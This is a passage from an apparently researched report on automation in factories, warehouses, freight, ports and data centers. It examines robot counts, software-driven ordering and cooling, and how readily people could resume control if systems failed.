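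Such plants are unusual even in China. Xinhua reports more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories there, over 9,000 "advanced" ones, and only 15 at the highest level. More than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers use AI, but that could range from a camera that inspects screws to software that runs a whole plant.

### How many humanoids work in factories

Humanoid robots fit into buildings designed for people, so they could in principle take over factory tasks that conventional robots have not. Few humanoids do such work yet, though counts vary widely between sources.

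The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The research firm IDC counted about 18,500. The IFR left out consumer and military models and counted only robots that operate autonomously in an environment designed for people, although it didn't require legs. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, said many of the robots sold were not doing productive work.

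Sales then grew very quickly. The research firms IDC, Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global published counts for the first half of 2026. Sellers reports IDC's figures, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's estimate.

| Research firm | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | Division by use |
| --- | --- | --- |
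| IDC | about 25,000 | about 30% real-world work; about 70% laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centers |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 13% manufacturing; 5% warehousing and logistics; about 19% service and guidance; over 60% entertainment, performance, data production and research |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | over 70% industrial and commercial |

The three totals are reasonably close, but the estimates of how many robots are in use vary much more. IDC's 30 percent is about 7,500 robots doing real work. Smart Analytics' 70 percent is more than 13,000 in industrial and commercial use, even though its total is the smallest of the three.

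Counterpoint's finer categories help explain the conflict. Manufacturing and logistics together make up 18 percent of its total, or about 4,000 robots. Adding service and guidance, which includes robots in shops and pharmacies, brings the share to 37 percent, not far from IDC's figure. Reaching 70 percent would require also counting about half of the robots that Counterpoint puts under entertainment, data and research.

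The word "commercial" might cover many of these. A shopping center that hires a dancing robot is a commercial customer, and CGTN (2026) reported that IDC's largest category in 2025 was "entertainment and commercial performances." But Smart Analytics appears to treat performances as a separate use in describing Unitree's sales, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The 70 percent may also include robots used to collect data. Engineers may have a humanoid stack boxes in a mock warehouse to record its movements, and an analyst could classify that robot as either industrial or research equipment. There are many such robots because the Chinese government has set up "robot schools" to train physical AI systems. Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış* (2026) names these schools as one of the biggest sources of demand. An analyst might also classify robots by their buyer,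 so that a humanoid in a carmaker's laboratory would count as industrial. Without a breakdown, Smart Analytics' figure is weak evidence that humanoids are doing factory work.

Even humanoids that reach factories may be there on trial. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10 percent of the humanoids built in 2025 went into real-world applications, mostly in small proof-of-concept projects. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's latest count, which suggests that this hasn't changed much. Makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, but most of the growth came from places such as theme parks and shops. One Chinese theme park group expects to have about 1,000 humanoids by the end of the year. Counterpoint still describes deployments in manufacturing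 and logistics as proofs of concept and expects clearer growth in those sectors in the first half of 2027.

Counterpoint's 13 percent share for manufacturing is about 2,900 humanoids in six months. If the IFR's forecast for 2026 is right, factories installed more than a hundred conventional robots for each humanoid.

### What the deployed humanoids do

The best-documented humanoid jobs involve moving objects from one place to another. At BMW's South Carolina plant, Figure 02 robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and helped build over 30,000 cars, or about three parts per car. Figure then retired the robots, and BMW is now testing a different humanoid, Hexagon Robotics' AEON, in Leipzig. BMW sees humanoids as a supplement to its existing automation.

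Agility's robot Digit carries totes, the plastic boxes that warehouses use to move goods. Sellers reports that it has moved more than 100,000 of them at a GXO Logistics warehouse in Georgia. At sites belonging to Schaeffler, a maker of machine parts, it moved about 25,000 with an "operational accuracy" of roughly 98 percent, according to Agility's own filing. If that means that two totes in every hundred went wrong, people had about 500 errors to fix. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of error, since a crooked tote takes seconds to straighten and a dropped load of bearings takes much longer to clear. Sellers points out that each deployment covers a single task in a controlled area, and that 100,000 totes is a small volume for a large distribution center.

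Chinese robot makers are trying slightly more varied work. Agibot's G2 robots load machines and assemble parts for Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer, and Joyson, which makes car components. Galbot has tested a humanoid on production lines at the battery maker CATL. UBTECH, whose Walker S is mainly for car and electronics factories, has raised its 2026 shipment target for that model to 5,000, up from 2,000–3,000. Published results from these plants are scarcer than sales targets, so it is hard to judge how much the robots accomplish.

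Tesla has by far the largest production plans. It began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California, in the last quarter of 2026. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors that reaching 20,000 robots a week would take at least a year, and that sales to other companies would probably start around the end of 2027. At that rate Tesla would make about a million humanoids a year, more than all the industrial robots installed in the world's factories in 2025. IDC expects the whole industry to ship only 750,000 humanoids in 2030, so either Tesla will miss its target by years or IDC's forecast is much too low.

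Forecasters have underestimated humanoid sales before. At the start of 2026, Morgan Stanley expected shipments of 14,000 humanoids in China that year, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and later to 50,000, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Forecasts of factory use, however, may be too high. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72 percent of installations in 2027, about four times the share that manufacturing and logistics had in the first half of 2026.

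Gartner is more cautious. It thinks wheeled robots built for a particular job will do better in busy warehouses for now. It expects fewer than 100 companies to get humanoids past the experimental stage by 2028, and fewer than 20 to have them in production. But these figures are for companies, not robots, so Tesla would add only one to the total even if it put 100,000 of its own humanoids to work in its factories.

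### One supplier, many factories

A conventional robot arm can run the same program for years, but a robot with a learned model usually keeps changing after delivery because its supplier can improve the model. Typically, the robots send the supplier recordings of their work, especially their failures. The supplier retrains the model, tests the new version and sends it over the network to all the robots of that type. Fleet-management software tracks the robots, assigns their tasks and shows an operator which ones need help.

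Counterpoint expects humanoid makers to compete increasingly on how well they run this cycle. Galbot, for example, uses sales data from the shops where its robots work to improve the robots' software. Suppliers also have a financial reason to stay involved after a sale. IT Brief UK, reporting on IDC's research, describes a move toward rented robots, maintenance services and software platforms that bring in regular income.

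A factory benefits from staying connected to its robot supplier. If a robot in one plant keeps dropping a part, the supplier can fix the fault in every plant at once. But the connection also lets the supplier change how machines behave in factories it doesn't own, and a hijacker who gained access to it could do so too.

Suppose a factory manager rents fifty humanoids and, after an update, they start gripping a plastic casing hard enough to crack it. She can press the emergency stop, but she can't retrain the model herself and may not be able to find out what changed. She depends on the supplier to correct the robots or restore the previous version. She would depend on it much less if her contract let her test updates on one robot first and keep the old version.

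A few suppliers could hold this position in many factories. Counterpoint Research and Smart Analytics both found that Agibot and Unitree together accounted for about three quarters of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint found that their combined share fell to 55 percent in the third quarter, mainly because UBTECH grew. But hardware sales may understate the concentration, because one company's software can run robots from several makers. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) gives the example of Tennant, whose robots run on software from a separate company, Brain Corp. IDC expects more foreign makers to partner with American software companies because a US rule now restricts new foreign models.

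For now, most humanoids work where little depends on them, so a supplier that stopped or altered all of its robots would mainly affect theme-park visitors and researchers. The supplier's ability to do this would matter far more if its robots loaded most of a country's car-body lines.

### Control that robot counts do not measure

Most of the 5 million industrial robots follow programs that people wrote, so engineers still decide most of what factory arms do. There are too few learning robots for a national economy to depend on them. But a factory can lose the workers who could take over from its robots even if none of those robots learn. For example, a car plant that has welded with programmed arms for thirty years may have no welders left. The IFR's count does not distinguish that plant's arms from those that work beside an experienced welder who could take over at short notice.

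More useful measurements would include how often a production line needs a person, how long it can run without one, and how much workers could produce by hand. FANUC's 720 hours is a rare public figure for how long a line can run unattended. It also means that people have to return about once a month, so they could halt production by staying away.

At the Ansteel plant, people in the control center still direct the mills, though nobody works beside the machines. If the connection failed, they could drive the two kilometers to the plant, but they might not be able to run it if Ansteel had not kept manual controls there or if nobody on the shift had ever used them.

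## Warehouses, freight and ports

Even a lights-out factory that can run for a month needs metal delivered before it starts and trucks to take away its products. Shops, hospitals and power stations depend on logistics in the same way, so people who lost control of logistics would soon feel the effects everywhere else. Companies have automated logistics decisions much further than the physical work. Amazon, which operates more robots than any other organization, is the clearest example.

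### One parcel, from forecast to door

By the time a customer orders a kettle from Amazon, software has been making decisions about it for weeks. People and machines then share the work of moving it.

| Step | What senses | What decides | What acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting demand | Sales records | Forecasting model | Nothing moves yet |
| Buying stock | Counts of stock on hand and on order | Buying software | The supplier's workers and trucks |
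| Placing stock | Regional forecasts, free warehouse space | Placement software | Trucks, and mostly people unloading them |
| Picking | Scanners, cameras, bin records | Software that selects a bin and routes the robots | A robot brings the shelves and usually a person takes out the kettle |
| Packing and sorting | Barcode scanners, cameras | Sorting software | People and machines pack, robot arms sort, people load |
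| Driving between sites | A driver's eyes, or cameras and other sensors | Software plans the trip; a driver or a driving system steers | A truck |
| Delivery | A driver's eyes and phone | Software plans the stops; the driver deals with the street | A driver carries the parcel to the door |

Software makes the main decision in nearly every row, while people still do much of the work in the last column.

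Amazon's programs forecast demand for more than 400 million products every day, and the company uses the results to decide how many of each to keep at each site. After a customer orders, other programs choose a warehouse and a route. There, wheeled robots called Hercules carry whole shelving units to the pickers. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that a set of AI models called DeepFleet directs the robot traffic and, by Amazon's own figures, has cut the fleet's travel time by 10 percent.

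### How ordering passed to software

Amazon's employees used to decide which products the company bought. According to Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, a company history, managers concluded around 2011 that spreadsheets could not keep up with the firm's growth. Engineers ran randomized trials for several months, with algorithms managing some media products and staff managing others. Employees could override the algorithms but did so only a small percentage of the time. Around 2014, despite a warning at a meeting that "all hell will break loose," Amazon made whole product categories "100% automated". Afterward, products were in stock more often and costs fell.

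The low override rate could mean that the algorithms were nearly always right, or that the staff had too many products to check. Amazon Science doesn't report how often the overrides improved the results. After the change, many of the employees who had done the ordering left or took other jobs in the company, according to MIT Technology Review's *Amazon’s automation goes white collar*.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has published more detail about how such a system works. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe software that has set every restocking order for the goods Alibaba itself owns and sells on its Tmall site since October 2025. That covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse. (Other merchants on Tmall manage their own stock.)

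The software uses an old rule from inventory theory:

*order = target level − stock on hand and on the way*

With a target of 500 kettles, 320 on the shelves and 100 in transit, Alibaba's system orders 80. It orders nothing if the stock on the shelves and in transit already exceeds the target. Its method of setting the target is new. A neural network, trained by simulating ordering decisions on past sales, takes in details such as the product's category, upcoming promotions and delivery times, then weights a few measures of past and forecast demand to get the target. Alibaba aims to retrain the network every month and a half.

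Alibaba's staff still choose the network's goal, though they have handed over the individual orders. In one test, they valued a one-percentage-point drop in the share of days ending out of stock about as much as holding two days' less stock in the warehouse. A manager who wanted fuller shelves could change that weighting and retrain the network. The old rule also makes the output easier to understand, since a planner can see a target of 500 and judge whether it is sensible, at least for the few products she has time to check.

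Amazon has had more trouble explaining things such as why a product's stock has gone up. Hundreds of its staff answer such questions from sellers and others, and a single answer can take hundreds of hours of work, according to a vice president quoted by Amazon Science.

### Software that directs the workers

Amazon is now extending this kind of automation to the people in its warehouses. A program called Full Facility Load Balancing, which involves no robots, calculates about every three minutes where workers should be and recommends moving them, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish report on documents that Business Insider obtained. Amazon estimated that using the program widely would save nearly seven million working hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, roughly what a warehouse worker costs, so nearly all the savings would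 come from needing less labor.

Many managers resisted the system. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* describes one who asked engineers to turn it off immediately and promised to explain afterward. Managers complained that it took people away after brief dips in parcel volume, minutes before volume recovered, and that it ignored differences between workers. One asked whether the system understood that a tall, heavy man was better at chasing packages than a small 67-year-old woman. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that managers also found loopholes for adding staff hours.

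Amazon's documents argue that nobody can measure an algorithm's accuracy unless people follow it. The argument has some merit, because if managers always add two workers when the algorithm recommends eight, Amazon never learns whether eight would have been enough. But those managers are also the people most likely to notice when the algorithm is wrong, and the documents set a goal of enforcing its recommendations much more strictly in 2026.

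Amazon says that managers still make the final staffing decisions and that it is testing the technology at a small number of American sites. Dagens PS reports that the company plans to bring it to all its robotic distribution centers in North America during the year. Both accounts can be true if the pilot is about to expand. Managers would have less control over staffing, though, if they had to justify every departure from the program to their superiors.

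Workers on the floor have long had less say in their work. Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions, describes an Amazon worker who has to meet a pace set by an algorithm without really knowing how Amazon calculates it. Robots can set the pace too, because pickers have to keep up with the shelves the robots bring. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study that found evidence that faster work contributed to a higher rate of minor injuries at robotic warehouses, though severe injuries were less common there.

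Such systems can also fail in ways that people have to fix. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon's software for personal leave jammed and sent workers a flood of notices saying they had abandoned their jobs. Human resources staff rushed to save those jobs, according to SHRM, a human resources association.

### A million robots and record hiring

Amazon deployed its millionth robot in June 2025. It had about 1.58 million employees at the end of that year, and GeekWire puts its warehouse workforce at about 1.2 million. Comparing the robot and worker counts overstates how far automation has progressed, because many of the robots only carry shelves or carts. Robot arms come closer to replacing a person's hands, and Infobae reports that Amazon expects to more than double the number it uses in 2026. Amazon has used Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, at sites in Spokane and Hamburg since 2025,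 but doesn't plan to use it more widely until 2027.

Amazon reportedly plans to avoid hiring 160,000 Americans by 2027, a figure projected to reach 600,000 by 2033 according to the same New York Times reporting (JawaPos, *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang*, 2026). Amazon replied that the documents reflected only one team's view (Fortune, 2025). The company is still hiring, and in October 2026 it announced its largest-ever recruitment of Christmas workers (Hale, *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*, 2026).

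Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, has grown from about 1,000 employees in 2023 to more than 3,000, even though five kinds of robot work there. IBTimes UK's *Who Knows?* (2026) reports a manager's estimate that one Robin arm, which sorts parcels, does work that once took two to seven people. Amazon attributes the growth in staff mainly to demand. It says its newest warehouses are 25 percent more productive. A warehouse with that gain needs a fifth fewer people to handle the same number of parcels, but it will still hire if orders grow by half.

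People at the Tracy warehouse pack orders, load vehicles and clear jams. One employee, called the "quarterback" by colleagues, watches the machines and sends people to the ones that need help. "We call the shots," she said. That is true when machines need help, but if only the software has a record of where the goods are, a large staff is a poor measure of whether people could run the warehouse without it.

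Delivery stations, where drivers collect parcels for the last leg, have relied on people for longer. In Jacobin's *Amazon Workers Are Confronting Automation-Driven Speedup* (2025), a worker at a station in Queens, New York, writes that the station handles 60,000 to 100,000 packages a day with 200 to 500 people inside and up to 1,000 drivers. Amazon has begun installing machines in such stations.

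Companies do not keep every robot they introduce. In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms. By February 25, 2026, the company had stopped using it, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) on Amazon's own website. Fadilpasic attributes the decision to high costs and problems putting the system into practice. It is hard to tell how many other projects have disappointed, because Amazon both develops the robots and is their main customer, and BTW Media notes that independent comparisons are scarce.

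### Trucks without drivers

Driverless trucks now carry freight commercially, though they are much rarer than warehouse robots. In the fall of 2026, the American company Aurora Innovation had about 30 of them on fixed routes such as the highway between Dallas and Houston. By October 8, they had driven more than 500,000 miles with nobody at the wheel since the commercial launch, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* A human long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so that is about as far as five drivers would go in a year.

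FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* reports that Aurora expected to have 200 trucks by the end of 2026 and aims for 1,000 by the end of 2027 and 30,000 by 2030. Even 30,000 would be only about 1 percent of the heavy trucks in the United States. These targets deserve some doubt because *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the industry in the early 2020s as a "graveyard" of failed startups and research projects. But Aurora now has paying customers, and trucking companies have agreed to buy hundreds of its trucks.

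Its competitor Kodiak began with an easier job, hauling sand for an energy company in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. It plans to have 100 trucks there by the summer of 2027. It also planned to start driverless trips for IKEA between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026. For local deliveries, Chinese companies such as Neolix have put thousands of small driverless vans on the road, mostly to carry parcels between depots and pickup points. A person usually still has to get the parcel from the pickup point to the customer.

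American rules required truck drivers who stopped on the shoulder to get out and set up warning triangles, which a driverless truck can't do. In October 2026 the federal trucking regulator granted an exemption that lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons on the cab instead. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* describes heavy opposition from independent truckers and safety groups. The exemption removed one of the last jobs that the law reserved for a person in the truck.

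People still load, inspect, refuel and repair the trucks. Aurora's remote staff can send guidance to a truck that encounters something unusual, but they don't steer it remotely. If the driving software failed everywhere at once, a company could put drivers back in the cabs if it could find them. A company with 30 trucks could do that in an afternoon, but one with 30,000 would need tens of thousands of licensed drivers whom nobody had kept on the payroll.

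### Container terminals

Ports have had driverless vehicles far longer than highways have. A terminal in Rotterdam opened with them in 1993. In a highly automated terminal, software assigns each container a place in the yard. A crane lifts the container off the ship, often with an operator watching on a screen in an office. A driverless vehicle then takes it to the yard, where an automated crane stacks it. Workers still release the bars and locks that hold the containers together on the ship, repair the machines, and deal with damaged containers.

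Automation can greatly reduce the number of workers needed. When an automated terminal opened in the Chinese port of Qingdao in 2017, its general manager told the state news agency Xinhua that unloading a ship took nine workers instead of 60. The operator was promoting its new terminal, and the figure may leave out the people who maintain the equipment and software.

Speed has been more disappointing. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated ports had cut their operating expenses by 15 to 35 percent but their productivity had fallen by 7 to 15 percent, and it named trouble handling exceptions as one reason. A crane driver who sees a container sitting crooked can nudge it into place, while an automated crane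 may stop and hold up every vehicle behind it.

These comparisons are several years old, and newer terminals may do better. They suggest that a port operator might automate even if it makes ships wait longer, because the operator saves the wages and the shipping lines bear much of the delay. In the United States, dockworkers' contracts limit how much operators can automate.

### Thin stocks and manual working

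How long people can manage without a logistics network depends partly on how much is already on the shelves, and software tends to reduce that amount. Xie and colleagues estimate that in April 2025, after Alibaba had handed most of its ordering to a new system, imported products spent an average of about one day less in stock and domestic products about two days less. Products didn't run out noticeably more often. Alibaba valued the reduction at 350 million yuan, assuming a total stock of 5 billion yuan.

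The company saves about 13.3 million yuan (roughly $2 million) a year in capital costs by holding 7 percent less stock. Its customers lose a buffer that they would need only if deliveries stopped. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the system may keep too little stock if delivery times become very unpredictable, because it trains on fixed delivery times. Deliveries are likely to become unpredictable in the disruptions in which the extra stock would help.

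If people took over Alibaba's ordering and spent one minute a week on each of its million combinations, the company would need about 420 full-time planners. Finding that many at short notice would be hard, but not impossible for a large company. A better fallback might be a much simpler program that reorders whatever sold last week. It would waste money, but people could understand and correct it. Taking over the ordering for Amazon's network would be harder because planners would face hundreds of millions of products. According to Amazon Science, the task was already too big for any team in 2011.

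The best-known test of running logistics by hand came from a cyberattack. On June 27, 2017, malicious software called NotPetya disabled the computers of Maersk, the Danish company that was then the world's largest container line. The cause was malicious, but a bad update would have left the company with much the same problem. It had ships and terminals all over the world, and its staff had no working computers to check what was in the containers. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. He said volume fell by only 20 percent during that time because employees handled the rest by hand.

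This result is evidence that a network dependent on software can keep operating without it. But the 80 percent figure comes from Maersk's chairman and is an average for the whole company. Some terminals closed for days, and trucks lined up outside. The attack cost Maersk an estimated $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk also had advantages that a newer network might lack. Its ships had crews, and most of its terminals had crane drivers. Every container has a painted number, so a clerk could walk along a stack and list the containers by hand. A clerk couldn't do this in the imaginary warehouse, because its bins are identical.

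## Data centers and their power supply

Maersk's staff recovered its network in ten days because they could get to the company's computers and reinstall them. Companies increasingly keep such computers in someone else's buildings. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 800 owners and operators. It found that, for the first time, outside facilities and cloud services handle a larger share of computing work than companies' own data centers.

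Automating data centers differs from automating warehouses because AI systems run in data centers. An AI system can direct robots on another continent, but it will eventually stop if nobody repairs the machines it runs on. People do nearly all of these repairs today, so they could in principle halt the system by stopping work. Robots that did the repairs would reduce this dependence on people, even if the operator bought them only to save on wages.

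The largest sites use as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing power as of November. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The figures for the sites are estimates from satellite images, permits and similar evidence, and about one in five is probably off by a factor of more than 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

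### How much runs without people

| Function | What software and machines do in 2026 | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling | Adjust fans, pumps and water temperature, at some sites with learned models | Set the limits, maintain the equipment |
| Power management | Switch to batteries and generators when the grid fails | Test, repair and refuel |
| Workload placement | Choose a server for each job and restart jobs elsewhere after a failure | Set priorities |
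| Fault detection | Detect most faults and, at Google, diagnose most of them | Diagnose the hard cases |
| Hardware replacement | Move racks and press power buttons; other repairs are on trial | Nearly all repairs |
| Security | Control doors and cameras; robot dogs patrol some sites | Respond to intruders |
| Construction | Little beyond design software and single tasks | Nearly everything |

In data centers, as at Amazon, software makes many of the decisions while people do most of the physical work. Assigning computing jobs to machines is the most fully automated task, because a large site starts far more jobs than staff could assign by hand. Researchers have also trained software to plan computing jobs and airflow together, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026). The review also reports that studies of forecasting rarely measure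 how much energy a better forecast saves.

Most operators are much more cautious than Google. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators which decisions they would trust a well-trained AI system to make. Seventy-one percent would trust it to analyze sensor data or rank alarms, but 31 percent would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within a fixed range, down from 35 percent a year earlier. Sixteen percent would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment, and 9 percent would not let it make any decisions. These figures measure willingness, so actual use may be lower.

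Fortune (2026), citing Business Insider, reports high demand from AI companies for robot dogs, four-legged machines such as Boston Dynamics' Spot. They patrol a site, but human guards still have to deal with anyone the robots find.

Construction needs the most people. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, expects factories and data centers to require hundreds of thousands of workers, including electricians, plumbers and carpenters, according to Infobae's *Meta estaría probando robots para reparar servidores y conectar cables* (2026). Nvidia sells chips for these buildings, so Huang has a commercial interest in their construction, but 38 percent of operators in the survey also reported a lack of electrical skills, up 13 percentage points from 2023.

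### From advice to control in Google's cooling

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and chips that get too hot slow down or shut off. Google's AI company DeepMind began by advising on cooling. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the site's energy efficiency under different settings. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could discard recommendations that would exceed a limit. Staff decided whether to follow the rest.

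The 40 percent in the title is the cut in energy used for cooling. Engineers measure a whole site with power usage effectiveness (PUE):

*PUE = total power of the facility ÷ power of its computing equipment*

The part of a site's PUE above 1 is overhead, and Google's overhead fell by 15 percent. At an efficient site with a PUE of 1.10, the same cut would lower the PUE to 1.085 and total electricity use by about 1.4 percent. At a site with this year's average PUE of 1.52, it would save about 5 percent. Even a 1.4 percent saving would be worthwhile at a site as large as New Carlisle, where it would amount to roughly 15 megawatts.

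By 2018 the software was adjusting the cooling equipment itself. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that the data center staff suggested this because carrying out the software's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The staff gave up the decision for an ordinary reason, to get the savings without the work.

Every five minutes, the new system collected sensor readings, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the one that would use the least energy within the safety limits. It discarded actions when it had low confidence in its predictions. The chosen settings went from the cloud to the data center, where a local control system checked them against its own limits. Staff could leave AI mode at any time, returning the site to its conventional automatic rules. Energy savings grew from 12 percent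 at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. The savings were lower than in 2016 partly because Google had confined the software to a narrower range of settings, which it planned to widen as the technology matured.

Google's older cooling rules are a good fallback for the AI. If the AI failed, Google would lose some energy savings but keep its cooling, as long as someone had maintained those rules. However, the rules are also software, so having them is little evidence of whether staff could run the plant by hand.

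Google reported these savings itself. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the 2016 result for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a later trial of learned control in a working data center that saved 14 to 21 percent. Meta (2024) reported that its own system, in use since 2021, cut supply fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent in one pilot region. The benefit seems real, though often smaller than Google reported.

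Researchers have also tried the method outside data centers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments in two commercial buildings, where a learned program chose the settings and conventional controllers applied them. When the program could find no safe action, it returned control to the building's usual procedure.

Jim Gao, who worked on Google's system, now runs Phaidra, a company that sells cooling software. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, which can take three to five minutes. Phaidra's software monitors the electricity going into the racks and can change the cooling in under ten seconds. Phaidra (2026) reports that the software reduced temperature overshoots by 75 to 80 percent in tests at working sites. The cloud company CoreWeave is extending it across its liquid-cooled data centers.

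Operators now keep the coolant colder than necessary as a buffer against sudden heat. Phaidra wants them to run it warmer, under its faster control software, and use the saved power for computing. That makes commercial sense, but it would leave staff less time to react if the software failed. A site could also come to depend on the software, because returning to the slower controller would mean running the coolant colder again and giving up some computing.

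### Software diagnoses and technicians repair

Large AI clusters break down often. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 15 to 18 minutes between failures in a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. That is 80 to 96 failures a day. One failure can halt a training run across the whole cluster, so quick repairs are worth a lot of money.

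Google's HardwareDx system shortens the search for the broken part in a machine that has more than 100 replaceable parts. Monitoring software first takes the faulty machine offline and tests it for several hours. HardwareDx then combines the test results with a model of how the parts are connected to estimate the probability that each part is faulty. If the estimate for any part exceeds 50 percent, the system prescribes the next step in a repair plan. For a faulty processor, a technician would first take it out and put it back, then replace it, and finally replace the motherboard. The machine is tested again after each attempt.

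In a trial on working machines, automatic diagnosis covered 93.9 percent of cases on machines with Nvidia's H100 chips and 82.8 percent on one type of machine with Google's own chips. Google's earlier hand-written rules had covered 83.1 and 72.9 percent, so engineers had automated most of the diagnosis before this model was introduced. Average repair time fell by 18.3 percent on the H100 machines and 16.1 percent on the Google ones, although the H100 figure is fairly uncertain because it comes from only 225 repairs. Expert technicians take over when repeated attempts fail.

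In most of these repairs, software chooses the repair and a technician carries it out. The technician could refuse a bad instruction, but may have little basis for judging it. Google still needs technicians' cooperation, and Wen and colleagues restrict one version of the system to repairs that technicians have often made before, because they worry that unusual instructions could damage equipment or make technicians lose trust in the system.

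Meta is also testing robots that do physical work in its data centers. Most of what is public about these tests comes from WIRED's interviews with current and former workers, which TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes. Since June 2025, two robots from Watney Robotics have practiced swapping network cables at Meta's campus in Altoona, Iowa. They are slower than technicians and work under supervision. At a site in Ohio, Meta is testing machines that remove and reinsert components, and it is also trying a robotic arm that turns servers off and on.

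Simpler machines are already in regular use. Robots move heavy racks and track inventory at several Meta sites, and some buildings have a mechanical finger that presses a power button when a remote worker tells it to, according to *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (Bai, 2026). The inventory robots have trouble with corners, and their grayscale cameras can't tell a green light from a red one. One technician guessed that the cable robots, which are still on trial, could take over up to 80 percent of some people's work if they succeed. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that the industry has many demonstrations but no proven solution.

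### Staffing and unattended sites

Data centers employ few people for their size. AI data centers typically have between 15 and 300 workers, according to an analysis cited in Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is an exception, with 7,500 jobs expected during construction and 1,000 permanent ones. Epoch AI projects 1,632 megawatts of computing power there in 2028, or about 0.6 permanent jobs per megawatt. Developers' job promises are uncertain. The developers of a planned site in Queensland, Australia, promise 1,400 permanent jobs, but the analysis cited in Information Age would predict about 700.

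Some data center technicians and engineers can work off site. About 11 percent of job postings for these roles were remote in 2025, up from 6 percent in 2024, according to IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers* (2026). Donnellan and colleagues found that 53 percent of operators struggle to find qualified candidates, up from 46 percent the year before. Like manufacturers that are short of workers, these operators may buy robots to fill the gaps.

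An executive at the chip maker Analog Devices told WIRED that more customers want humanoid robots to run their data centers, because the halls could then be dark and hotter, Bai reports. That would save on lighting and cooling. It would also make the halls harder for people to work in, so the owner would be less able to fall back on human workers if the robots failed.

Designs for data centers in orbit show what a site without resident staff would need. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes robots do the servicing and allows about 3 to 4 tonnes of replacement hardware per megawatt each year. At a gigawatt, that would be 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes a year, and the design still calls for warehouses, repair facilities and technical staff. Conditions are harsher in space than on the ground, but an unstaffed site on the ground would also need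 people elsewhere to supply it.

### Power and the grid

Backup power is one of the oldest automatic systems in a data center. When the grid fails, batteries take the load before anyone could make a decision, and they carry it while the generators start. This equipment sometimes fails. In Uptime's data, 56 percent of operators with a recent damaging outage named power as the main cause. Uptime doesn't count grid failures as a cause, so these were mostly problems with on-site equipment, which people had to repair.

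Automatic protection in data centers can also cause problems outside the building. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Each building's equipment protected its own servers, but nobody had chosen the combined effect, a sudden loss of demand that disturbed the grid. Staff had to reconnect the sites by hand.

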